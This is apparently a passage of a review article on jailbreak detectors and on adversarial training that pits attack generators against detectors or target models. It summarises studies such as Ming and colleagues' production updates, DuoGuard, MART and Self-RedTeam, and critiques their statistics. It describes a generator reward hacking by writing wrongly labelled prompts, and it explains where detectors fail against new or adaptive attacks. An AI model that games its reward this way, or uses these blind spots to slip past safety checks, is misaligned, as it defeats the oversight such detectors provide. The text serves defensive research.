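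Active Monitoring is too slow and expensive to run on every prompt. It acts only after the target has replied, and it needs a separate program to recognise the harmful reply. On the main corpus, it caught 81.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than the ordinary detector did. The researchers see it mainly as a way to alert analysts to new attacks, which they could then add to the detector's training data.

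Newer detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public detectors on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 that Young wrote for the study. The most accurate detector overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

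One explanation is that the detector was trained on the published prompts or close copies. But many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research or company business, while the published attacks were mostly older forum jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. The new prompts may therefore be harder to detect, or people may disagree more about whether they are harmful. Young reports high agreement between his annotators, which makes the second possibility less likely, but he would need new prompts in the old styles to separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

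A small gap in performance between old and new prompts isn't enough to recommend a detector, since one that does badly on both also has a small gap. The smallest gap in the study was 6.5 points, for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which was also one of two detectors that sometimes wrote harmful content when asked for a verdict.

Better training methods have not yet solved the problem. Fomin tried several standard remedies for changes in data, including adversarial training and giving some examples more weight, but none closed the gap between his results on familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

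### Six updates in production

Developers can still quickly update a detector that can't anticipate new families of attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated a commercial detector from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company, since April 2026. The detector has 1.7 billion parameters, and the paper covers six rounds of updates.

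A round starts when the company's security staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts of the same kind, and a program checks their labels and format. The current detector classifies each prompt that passes several times. The system keeps every prompt that the detector gets wrong or is uncertain about, along with some of the easy ones. It then trains a fresh copy of the underlying language model on these prompts and the data kept from earlier rounds. If the new detector does well on the new threat and isn't much worse on old ones, it replaces the current version.

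Three of the six threats were jailbreak techniques: role-play, mathematical notation, and rewriting requests in classical Chinese. The other three, gambling and two kinds of misinformation (one about territorial sovereignty), were subjects the detector had not covered. The company was extending its rules to cover these subjects, since the prompts didn't have to disguise anything.

Ming and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score,

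$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of attacks flagged, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of attacks missed. A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Threat, in order of update | Before its own update | After its own update | After all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Territorial misinformation | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
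| Gambling | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Mathematical notation | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The detector kept what it had learnt, probably because each version trained on all the retained data. But the updates improved it mainly on threats that people had already found. Its score on mathematical notation rose only from 58.0% to 68.7% over the first five updates, then to 97.0% with the update that covered that threat.

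A single F1 score also doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. The original detector scored 84.1% on role-play, where it caught 97.4% of the attacks but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless prompts. After the role-play update, it caught 97.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.7% of the harmless prompts, so nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On gambling, the original detector instead missed more than half of the harmful prompts.

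The final version beat older detectors with up to 9 billion parameters on the test prompts from Sangfor's own traffic. This is evidence that updating helps, but not that the design is better, because the other detectors had not trained on examples of these threats. The final version also scored between 92% and 97% on published attacks that use the same three techniques. All of these are the company's own results, although it has released the test sets.

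Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. It failed partly because the models that write the training prompts are weak in such languages.

### Who notices the new attack?

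The 16 to 24 hours start only after staff have found the threat. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable, so staff collect them from customers' reports, internal tests, research papers and security forums. To find new subjects, a program looks for conversations that are far in meaning from the training data and groups similar ones. It passes only groups of at least 30 conversations to staff, so they may never see a rare attack.

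*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) instead describes a detector with an automatic trigger that updates it only when a prompt looks unlike its training data, so it can't learn from an attack that looks ordinary. In Ming and colleagues' tests, the trigger never responded to either kind of misinformation, and the detector's final scores on them were 18.8% and 70.1%. It did much better on the three jailbreak techniques, which are closer to its intended use.

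An operator can also watch for a change in the detector's scores across many prompts. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this with four detectors and five kinds of change. The monitor correctly raised an alarm in 86.8% of cases. But the normal traffic was harmless and most of the changed traffic was harmful. A few attacks among thousands of ordinary prompts would change the scores far less. Leong also points out that the test measures whether the scores changed, not whether the detector became less accurate. If new attacks receive the same low scores as harmless prompts, the monitor will miss them.

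### Adaptive attackers and benchmark scores

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attackers drove the true positive rates of published detectors close to zero. Those attackers knew everything about the detector and the target model, which outsiders rarely do with a commercial system, and the targets were small open models from 2023. The researchers' own detector still caught 85% of adaptive attacks, but they designed that test themselves, and someone else might find a better attack.

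Attackers who know less can be much less successful. The people who tested Anthropic's latest classifiers could also adapt, but they had no access to the system's internals and found only one high-risk attack. The result of an adaptive test therefore depends on both the detector and the attackers' knowledge, time and tools.

Adaptive attacks may still be easier to detect in batches than one prompt at a time, because attackers make many related attempts through trial and error. For this reason, *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes comparing batches of prompts with normal traffic. This is again difficult because ordinary prompts greatly outnumber attacks.

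An attacker needs only one attack that works, but a benchmark score is an average over attacks that someone else chose. On a benchmark with equal numbers of attacks from 20 families, a detector scores 95% if it catches every attack from 19 families and none from the twentieth. It gets the same score if it catches 95% of the attacks from each family.

Someone who tries one attack from each family is certain to get past detector A within 20 tries, and can then succeed every time by using the twentieth family. Against detector B, 20 independent tries have a 64% chance of at least one success, but each new attack after that still has only a 5% chance. Scoring each family separately would reveal this difference and show how much the average depends on the benchmark's mix of attacks. With twice as many attacks from the twentieth family, detector A's score would fall to about 90% and detector B's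 would stay the same.

A low score on a fixed benchmark is more informative than a high one. Attackers can reuse any attack in the benchmark, so a detector that misses many of them is weak even against people who don't adapt. A high score is good evidence of protection against people who paste in old jailbreaks, provided that the false positive rate is low and the test prompts weren't in the training data. Even then, it is little evidence of protection against someone who studies the detector.

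If the developer keeps updating the detector, the number of attacks that succeed before each update matters more than the detector's score on any one date. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Ming and colleagues measured this number, because both groups started counting only after someone had found the attack.

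## What happened when generators and detectors were trained against each other?

Ming and colleagues' detector could learn a new kind of attack only after staff had found it. An attack generator trained alternately with the detector might find some attacks earlier. Four studies, one from 2023 and three from 2025, tried versions of this. Their detectors learn to flag harmful or toxic requests in general, not just jailbreaks.

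### Five rounds with a human labeller

O'Neill, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, started with 150 prompts chosen to be hard to classify. Half were problematic, meaning a chatbot should not answer them, and some of these hid a harmful request behind an innocent reason for asking. The other half were contentious questions that a chatbot should answer.

The generator was GPT-3.5, and the detector was ada, a small and basic OpenAI model. O'Neill and colleagues call the detector a "judge model", but people decided the correct labels. After fine-tuning ada on the 150 prompts, they ran five rounds, each with the same steps:

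1. GPT-3.5 read problematic prompts that the detector had passed as harmless, and wrote similar ones on other topics.
2. The detector classified each new prompt, and a person labelled it. The person discarded gibberish and refusals, and the round continued until it had produced 50 usable prompts.
3. The researchers added the 50 prompts to the training data, with the human labels, and fine-tuned the detector again.

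The five rounds added 250 prompts. The weights of the generator, GPT-3.5, never changed, so it could improve only from more examples in its input. The paper's abstract describes the generator as fine-tuned, but its methods section says only the detector was fine-tuned.

The researchers tested every version of the detector on the same set of about 100 prompts:

| Detector | Accuracy | Problematic prompts flagged |
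|---|---|---|
| ada after initial fine-tuning | 80.0% | 80% |
| After round 1 | 94.4% | 90% |
| After round 2 | 95.2% | 91% |
| After round 3 | 95.5% | 91% |
| After round 4 | 97.5% | 95% |
| After round 5 | 98.1% | 96% |
| GPT-4, without fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% |

Before any fine-tuning, ada had an accuracy of 44%, probably because it flagged every prompt. The results for GPT-4 and three other models imply that about 44% of the test prompts were problematic, so a detector that flagged everything would be right 44% of the time. The paper gives the share of problematic prompts that ada flagged as 0.00, but 1.00 would fit its other figures better.

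### Reading the fooling matrix

Accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show whether the generator was also improving. To find out, O'Neill and colleagues tested different versions of the generator against different versions of the detector. They recorded the success rates in a small cross-play matrix, which they called a fooling matrix.

Here is an invented example for the PIN assistant, with the share of each generator's attacks that get past each detector:

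| | First detector | Second detector | Third detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generator | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Second generator | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Third generator | 60% | 45% | 30% |

The table shows that both the generator and the detector were still improving in the third round. This isn't visible from same-round pairs alone, where the share of attacks that got through was 40%, 30% and then 30% again. The third detector let through only 10% of the second generator's attacks, compared with 30% for the second detector. The third generator got 45% of its attacks past the second detector, compared with 30% for the second generator.

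O'Neill and colleagues write that the detector improved faster than the generator, especially in the early rounds. They also write that their fooling rates fell along both the rows and the columns, and that this shows progress on both sides. A fall along a row does mean that the detector improved. But the generator had more examples in each lower row, so a fall down a column would mean that the extra examples made it worse at fooling the same detector.

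The generator may have fallen behind because it was imitating attacks that the next detector had just been trained to recognise. Its examples were prompts that had fooled an earlier detector, and the researchers trained the next one on those same prompts with the correct labels.

### What does 98.1% accuracy show?

With about 100 test prompts, the detector's lead over GPT-4 is probably not due to chance. If the detector got 98 of 100 right and GPT-4 got 85, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 93% to 99% and 77% to 91%. But the gain from round 1 to round 5 is only about four prompts.

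The accuracies of 94.4% and 98.1% also don't fit the stated test size of 100 prompts, because a single run on 100 prompts would give a whole-number percentage. The test set may have had a different size, or the figures may be averages over several runs.

O'Neill and colleagues chose the test prompts in the same way as the 150 training prompts, so a high score partly means that ada had learnt how these particular labellers judged prompts. GPT-4 was given no examples of their judgements. The researchers partly addressed this by giving GPT-3.5 a growing number of labelled examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5's AUC, the measure Fomin used for his classifiers, peaked in the low 0.90s, compared with 0.98 for the fine-tuned ada.

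The abstract describes the problematic test prompts as ones that GPT-4 had failed to detect, which makes the comparison with GPT-4 look less fair than it probably was. Taken literally, that description means GPT-4 should have flagged none of them, but it flagged 74%.

The final detector scored much lower on an outside test, with 59% accuracy on a public set of toxic comments. Further fine-tuning on 5,000 of these comments raised its accuracy to 88%, while an ada model without the earlier training reached 82% after fine-tuning on the same comments. The earlier training therefore seems to have helped beyond the original test, but not enough for the detector to be used on new material without more labels. Detecting toxic comments is also a different problem from detecting harmful requests, so 59% isn't an estimate of how well the detector would catch new attacks.

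The biggest question is whether training the generator and detector against each other caused the improvement, since ordinary extra data might have done nearly as well. Four fifths of the gain after initial fine-tuning came in the first round, which increased the training data by a third. To check this, O'Neill and colleagues would have needed to train another detector on 250 extra prompts that GPT-3.5 generated without access to the original detector's mistakes, which they did not do.

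They also acknowledge that the generated prompts lacked variety, possibly because the generator kept reusing types of prompts that had worked before. They had instructed the generator to vary topic and style, but could not fine-tune it.

The paper's formula for the detector's loss contains an error too. If $H_i$ is the human label and $C_i$ is the detector's score, the printed loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[H_i\log C_i+(1-H_i)\log C_i\big].$$

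The two terms add up to $\log C_i$ whatever the label is, so the human labels have no effect, and the loss is lowest when the detector gives every prompt a score of 1. The second logarithm should be $\log(1-C_i)$, as in the cross-entropy loss for detectors. The printed formula is almost certainly a misprint, because a detector trained with it would have flagged every prompt, and the actual detector raised almost no false alarms after the first round.

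### Rewarding a generator for the detector's loss

Having a person label every prompt limits how many prompts a contest between a generator and a detector can use. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) at Apple removed that limit by labelling each prompt safe or unsafe according to which kind they had asked the generator to write.

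The researchers first trained their 300-million-parameter detector on three public datasets, after removing examples that seemed mislabeled. They then made new training data in two ways. In the first, they took existing examples that were hard for the detector, left out the hardest as likely errors, and fine-tuned a larger language model on the rest. That model wrote 10,000 new prompts to train the detector, but it was not rewarded for beating the detector.

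In the second, they trained the generator by reinforcement learning. Its reward for a prompt $x$ with the label $y$ was the detector's loss,

$$r(x,y)=-\log q(y\mid x),$$

where $q(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the detector gives to that label. The generator therefore earned more when the detector was more confidently wrong. It then wrote another 10,000 prompts, and the researchers repeated the process once.

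They measured the results on ToxicChat, a dataset of real users' messages to a chatbot:

| Stage of training | F1 score | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Prompts from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Prompts from the rewarded generator | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Second round with the reward | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The F1 score fell at every stage, while the area under the precision-recall curve rose and then fell. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the true positive rate. The curve shows how they trade off as the threshold changes, so the area under it depends on how well the detector ranks prompts, whereas the F1 score depends on precision and recall at one threshold.

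Suppose a test has 10 attacks and 90 harmless prompts, and a detector flags 8 of the attacks and 2 of the harmless prompts. Its F1 score is 0.80. If retraining raises all the scores but keeps their order, the same threshold might now flag all 10 attacks and 12 harmless prompts. The F1 score would drop to 0.63, though a higher threshold would return it to 0.80. The area under the curve would stay the same throughout.

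Something like this may have happened at the first new stage, where the ranking improved but the F1 score fell. But that stage came before the adversarial reward was added. With the reward, the ranking became slightly worse in the first round and much worse in the second, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

Ilin and colleagues based their main results on the detector in the second row of the table, which had not trained on any prompts from the rewarded generator. Its F1 score on WildGuard, one of the datasets it had trained on, was 0.848, compared with 0.818 for the detector trained only on cleaned data. On HarmBench, which it had not trained on, it scored 0.874, compared with 0.839. But HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so false alarms can't lower a detector's score on it. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, also outside its training data, the detector scored 0.615, compared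 with 0.814 for an earlier published detector.

### How a generator corrupts the labels

The researchers read the rewarded generator's prompts and found that it wrote unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task the reward should measure.

The reward formula strongly favors this strategy. Suppose the developers of the PIN assistant ask a generator for a harmless message, and it writes an obvious demand for the PIN. A good detector gives "attack" a probability of 99% and "harmless" 1%. The detector is right, but the message is labeled "harmless" in the training data, so the generator's reward is $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6. A confusing message that leaves the detector at 50% gets only 0.69, and a plainly harmless one gets 0.01.

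A more accurate detector makes the problem worse, because it gives a lower probability to the wrong label. If it assigned a 99.9% probability to the message being an attack, the reward would rise to 6.9. The generator can therefore get the highest reward by writing easy prompts with the wrong label, although the developer wants difficult prompts with the right one.

The detector then trains on these prompts. Suppose its data has 900 blunt demands for the PIN labeled "attack", and the generator adds 1,000 similar ones labeled "harmless". If the detector can't tell the two groups apart, it will score them all at about 900/1,900, or 0.47, and at a threshold of 0.5 it will stop flagging the easiest attacks in the collection.

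Label errors can build up even if nobody trains the generator. Suppose 5% of generated prompts are mislabelled by accident, and a developer keeps only those where the detector's output differs from the label, because they look like the detector's mistakes. If the detector is right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 prompts the developer will keep about 48 that the detector got wrong and about 48 that it got right but were mislabelled, so about half of the kept examples will have the wrong label.

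The next table repeats this calculation for other detectors, and adds a label check that removes 90% of the wrong labels and none of the right ones:

| Detector's accuracy | Wrong labels among kept prompts | Wrong labels after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 5% |
| 95% | 50% | 9% |
| 99% | 84% | 34% |

As the detector improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, so a growing share of its apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. Later rounds therefore need more reliable labels than earlier ones. O'Neill and colleagues avoided this problem by having a person label each prompt, although people disagree about borderline cases too.

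Ilin and colleagues don't report how many labels were wrong, and their published examples are not very clear evidence. Of five supposedly safe prompts from the rewarded generator, one asks about manipulating people, but another asks for a research paper on green energy. Still, wrong labels would explain why performance fell, and the reward strongly encourages the generator to produce them.

When the researchers used reinforcement learning methods that put fewer limits on how much the generator could change, it soon wrote only repeated symbols or near-identical lines. When they trained the detector too briefly, the generator could exploit it with trivial examples, and the detector then overfitted to them.

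Choosing better data helped much more than training the generator and detector against each other. In a separate experiment, Ilin and colleagues generated a million variations on public prompts and kept only those close in meaning to real ToxicChat examples. The F1 score on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 with all the variations to 0.77 with the selected ones, and the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.56 to 0.79. Because the selection used examples from ToxicChat, these gains may not carry over to other kinds of prompt.

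### An attack model for a detector that looks things up

Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025), another group at Apple, used a different reward in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*. Their detector searches a store of labelled examples and reads the most similar ones along with each new prompt. This can help when the prompt alone is misleading. For example, a request for songs like one with a violent title looks less alarming if the store contains that title. But the search can also return a misleading example, such as a racist sentence that shares most of its words with a harmless one.

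To prepare the detector for bad examples, the researchers trained an attack model to rewrite the stored ones. Its reward was

$$r=\begin{cases}1-q(y^*\mid x) & \text{if the detector is wrong}\\ 0 & \text{if it is right,}\end{cases}$$

where $y^*$ is the correct label. With two labels, a successful attack earns between 0.5 and 1. This limits the profit from a wrong label. If the detector gives the recorded label a probability of 1%, the reward is 0.99, compared with 0.6 for a genuine mistake at 40%. Under Ilin and colleagues' formula, the rewards would be 4.6 and 0.92. A mislabelled prompt still earns more, and Guo and colleagues don't describe a check that a rewritten example keeps its label.

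Any wrong labels would probably do less damage here, because the rewritten text serves only as background for the detector, which still learns to give the original user's prompt its original label. The attack model therefore mainly teaches the detector to ignore bad background information and does not supply new labeled attacks.

Reinforcement learning raised the attack model's success rate by about 6% compared with prompting alone. Guo and colleagues don't report either success rate or say whether 6% means percentage points. They generated the altered examples before the detector's training began, so the two models weren't trained in alternating rounds.

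In a controlled comparison on six datasets, the researchers trained three versions of a 395-million-parameter detector on WildJailbreak alone. The average F1 score was 0.557 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.563 with retrieved examples, and 0.600 with retrieved examples and adversarial changes. The attack model was only one of four changes in the third version, along with different search methods, small errors in the text, and a looser rule for what counts as similar. The looser rule alone raised the share of ToxicChat prompts that came with any retrieved examples from 14% to 79%. The 0.037 gain over retrieved examples alone therefore can't be credited to the attack model.

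Across the ten datasets in the main results, the full method raised the simple average of the F1 scores from 0.849 to 0.867 for a detector of the same size. Guo and colleagues say that eight of these datasets are out-of-distribution because the detector's training data came from the other two. But according to an appendix, they used the training portion of each dataset to train the detector and fill its store of examples. If so, the detector could look up prompts from the same sources as the test prompts, and none of the ten datasets measures how well it handles an unfamiliar kind of attack.

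### DuoGuard and its equilibrium

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained a generator and a detector against each other mainly to get training data in languages other than English. Their detector, DuoGuard, has 500 million parameters. They started with about two million labelled examples, 81% of them in English and the rest in French, Spanish and German.

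The generator is instructed to write several new versions of each example in a chosen language, keeping the original label. The current detector classifies them, and the researchers add the ones it gets wrong to the training data. They then train a new detector from scratch on all the data so far. They also train the generator on pairs of its own prompts, making the better prompt in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable.

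Deng and colleagues guarded against the failure that Ilin and colleagues described. A copy of the generator from before its training rates how harmful each new prompt is, and the system discards prompts whose rating doesn't match the intended label. The rating also affects which prompt counts as better:

| Does the detector get it wrong? | Does the rating match the label? | Use in training the generator |
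|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Preferred |
| No | Yes | Rejected |
| Yes | No | Rejected, if no prompt of the type above is available |
| No | No | Not used |

If the rating is correct, a prompt that fools the detector only because its label is wrong can therefore never be the preferred one. But the rating comes from another language model, so the generator can still be rewarded for prompts that this model rates incorrectly. Based on the earlier calculation, even a check that removes 90% of wrong labels may not be enough once the detector is very accurate. Deng and colleagues don't report how often the ratings matched human judgments.

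They also offer a mathematical argument that the contest settles down. They describe it as a game with the objective

$$\min_q\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-\log q(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0),$$

where $p$ is the generator, $p_0$ is its starting version and $q$ is the detector. The generator tries to raise the detector's loss, with the usual penalty for drift, and the detector tries to lower it. Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. They also prove that the two sides approach it if each repeatedly makes its best response to the other and $\beta$ is large enough.

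The proof assumes that the number of possible texts is finite, that each side can find its exact best response, and that the detector never gives either label a probability below some minimum, $\gamma$. It also assumes that every possible text has at least a probability $\alpha$ of coming from the generator. Each pair of steps then multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by at most

$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta\,\gamma^{\,1+1/\beta}},$$

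where $\delta$ is a lower limit on a sum in the generator's formula. Convergence follows if this number is below 1.

That condition is very hard to meet. If there are $N$ possible texts, their probabilities add up to 1, so $\alpha$ can't be more than $1/N$. Even with the most favourable values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$, $\beta$ must then exceed $8N$. With just 1,000 possible texts, $\beta$ would have to exceed 8,000, but Deng and colleagues used a value far below 1 in their experiments.

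Such a large penalty would also leave the generator almost unable to learn. By the earlier formula for penalised reinforcement learning, if $\beta$ is 8,000, a text with a reward of 4.6 becomes only 0.06% more probable relative to a text with a reward of zero. The proof therefore guarantees convergence only when the generator barely changes. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training might still converge with a smaller penalty, though the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

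The practical method also differs from the one in the proof because the detector trains on mistakes from all earlier rounds, not only on the current generator's prompts. Reaching an equilibrium wouldn't guarantee a good detector either. If the generator could write prompts that look the same whether their label is safe or unsafe, the detector could do no better than guess.

DuoGuard did well in tests whatever the theorem is worth. Its average F1 score on six English benchmarks was 74.9%, compared with 63.4% for Llama Guard 3, a Meta detector with 8 billion parameters. Its averages in the other three languages were between 71.9% and 73.9%. The English results varied a lot between benchmarks:

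| English benchmark | DuoGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3% | 88.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.8% | 79.0% |
| ToxicChat | 70.1% | 54.0% |
| BeaverTails | 86.1% | 70.1% |
| RTP-LX | 91.7% | 48.5% |
| XSafety | 48.5% | 40.5% |

DuoGuard had an advantage on ToxicChat and BeaverTails because its starting data included their training portions, although the researchers removed any prompts that also appeared in the tests. On the other four benchmarks, its average was still about nine points higher than Llama Guard 3's, but without RTP-LX, Llama Guard 3 was about two points ahead.

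Deng and colleagues report large gains for their detector, DuoGuard, in French, Spanish and German after the first round. Only 13% of the data generated in that round was in English, so the detector also received many more examples in the languages where it had been weakest. They didn't compare DuoGuard with a detector trained on the same number of ordinary translations, which would have shown how much training against the generator added.

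### Comparing the four contests

| Study | Who or what supplies the labels | Do the generator's weights change? | Are the test attacks independent of the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | A person labels every generated prompt | No, it only reads more examples | No, except for the test on toxic comments |
| Ilin and colleagues | The instruction to the generator | Yes, with the detector's loss as the reward | Two of the four datasets are |
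| Guo and colleagues | The original dataset, for each user's prompt | Yes, with a capped reward | Probably not, according to the appendix |
| Deng and colleagues | The original example, with a check by a language model | Yes, from pairs of better and worse prompts | Partly, as two of the six datasets share a source with the training data |

No study combined human labels, a generator that learns and a fully independent test. The studies that trained a generator relied on labels that the generator could get wrong. The study with the most reliable labels used a generator that couldn't learn.

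Ilin and colleagues came closest to testing whether adversarial training itself helps. They had both an ordinary generator and one trained with an adversarial reward write 10,000 prompts for the detector. The detector ranked ToxicChat prompts slightly worse with the adversarial generator's prompts, scoring 0.776 compared with 0.783. The small difference could be due to chance, and wrong labels may have hidden a real benefit, but the result gives no reason to prefer the adversarial reward.

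Paulus and colleagues trained the generator further against the hardened model, but the later studies leave out this test, which matters to a defender. None of the three 2025 studies reports how often a newly trained generator can beat the final detector, and O'Neill and colleagues' fooling matrix includes only a generator whose weights never changed.

A better experiment would train one detector on prompts from an ordinary generator and another on the same number of prompts from a generator trained with rewards. People who didn't know which generator had written each prompt would label both sets. The researchers would then test each detector on human-written attacks from a separate source, harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and prompts from a new generator trained to beat that detector.

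## When both sides keep learning, does the contest settle, cycle or collapse?

Suppose there are two families of attack on the PIN assistant, X and Y, and the developer trains the defender (a detector or the assistant itself) only on the latest attacks. After each round of training, 10% of attacks from the latest family still succeed, compared with 80% from the other. An attacker using X therefore switches to Y. The developer then trains on Y, the defender loses what it had learnt about X, and the attacker switches back. Attack success swings between 10% and 80% as long as this continues, and neither side ends up better than it was at the start.

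An attacker who picked a family at random each time would succeed 45% of the time, the average of 10% and 80%, whichever family the defender had trained on last. The developer could limit any attacker to a 45% success rate by keeping both versions of the defender and picking one at random for each prompt. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but the two sides never reach it by taking turns because each responds only to the other's last move.

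Now suppose that a defender trained on old and new attacks together lets through 25% of each family. The attacker gains nothing by switching, so the swings stop. This combined defender is worse against X than one that has just trained on X, but its worst case is 25% instead of 80%. The benefit depends on how much the defender can learn at once. If the combined defender let through 50% of each family, picking at random between the two specialised defenders would be better.

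### Forgetting, replay and populations of opponents

The swings come from forgetting. Fine-tuning on Y changes the same weights the model used to recognise X, and the new training data contains no examples of X to prevent this. Replay means mixing old attacks into each new round of training, as Ming and colleagues did with their commercial detector. It has to continue, because if the developer goes back to training on Y alone, the attacker can return to X.

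A population of opponents keeps old models rather than the old prompts that replay keeps. An old attacker can write new prompts, which can show whether the defender has learned to recognise the tactic or has only memorised the saved X prompts. Populations can also help attackers. An attacker that trains only against a defender specialised in X can succeed using only Y. If it also faces a defender specialised in Y, it has to learn both families and when to use each.

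A contest can also collapse if the attacker narrows to one kind of attack, as generators trained for success tend to do. It can also collapse if one side wins so often that the other has nothing left to learn from.

### What happens when the attacker stops winning?

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early contest between an attack generator and a target model. Both started as copies of a 65-billion-parameter Llama model that had learnt to follow instructions but had little safety training. The researchers wrote about 2,400 prompts by hand and used about 1,700 of them to train the attack generator to turn one harmful prompt into another on the same topic and in the same style.

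In each round, the attacker wrote variations on its previous successes, and the target answered them. Two reward models, trained to predict people's ratings, scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker, and answers that were both safe and helpful became training data for the target.

The table shows the share of answers that the safety reward model rated unsafe:

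| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts kept out of training | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompts from an Anthropic dataset | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's own new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The attacker's success rate rose slightly in the second round, even though the target was improving on both fixed tests, and then fell. When the rate neared 10%, Ge and colleagues found it hard to collect enough training data for another round. They suggest bringing in human testers or other attack methods at that point.

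The contest therefore slowed down because the attacker was failing, but human raters still judged 8.0% of the final target's answers to the hand-written prompts unsafe. The figure was 4.2% for Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained with extensive human red teaming.

The improvement was also smaller in the human ratings, where unsafe answers to the hand-written prompts fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, or by about half, than in the reward model's scores, where they fell by 85%. This may be because the target had learnt to score well with the reward model, which selected its training data. But the reward model also rated answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 unsafe about half as often as people did, so it may simply underestimate harm in the answers of fairly safe models.

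Updating the attacker seems to have mattered. When the researchers replaced it with a model that only read examples of successful attacks, the replacement succeeded least often and the target improved least. A search method that adds unreadable strings to requests succeeded most often in the first round, but became much less effective once the target had trained on its output. That training also did little to protect the target against the hand-written prompts.

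These results come from single-turn prompts and a 2023 model. They don't include tests of early attackers against later targets, so they can't show directly whether old attacks started working again. The steady fall on the hand-written prompts, which cover every combination of topic and style in the collection, makes widespread forgetting unlikely.

### What would an equilibrium guarantee?

In MART, the two sides took turns, one round at a time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both roles and learns from each batch of games. As the attacker, the model rewrites a plain request, and as the defender, it answers the rewritten version. In either role, it can reason before it writes, and that reasoning is hidden from the other role.

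The paper includes a theorem about the contest's endpoint. Suppose a reward model gives each answer a score $r$ between −1 and 1, where harmful answers score below zero and a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}[r(y_A,y_D)],$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the attacker's and defender's strategies, $y_A$ is the prompt and $y_D$ is the answer. At a Nash equilibrium, every answer scores at least zero. The defender could get zero by refusing everything, so its average at equilibrium can't be lower than that. If any prompt drew an answer that scored below zero, the attacker could send only that prompt and bring the average below zero, so the two strategies wouldn't be in equilibrium.

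The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. The X/Y contest also has an equilibrium, but the two sides never reach it because they take turns. The theorem's guarantee covers only what the reward model classifies as harmful, and it assumes an attacker that could find any prompt that works. A defender that refuses everything would also satisfy the guarantee.

To prevent that outcome, the researchers made half of the starting requests harmless. The defender loses points for refusing them, and the attacker gains points for provoking such a refusal. The attacker also gains points for keeping a harmful request harmful and a harmless one harmless.

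They compared self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks. For a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, the results were:

| Test | Before | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest attacks that succeeded | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks that succeeded | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
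| Harmless look-alikes answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play did better on the first two tests, though the starting requests for training also came from WildJailbreak. It made no difference on jailbreaks shared online, and it led the model to refuse slightly more requests that looked harmful but weren't. The defender trained on fixed attacks quickly reached a nearly perfect training score, which did not predict its weaker results on the first two tests.

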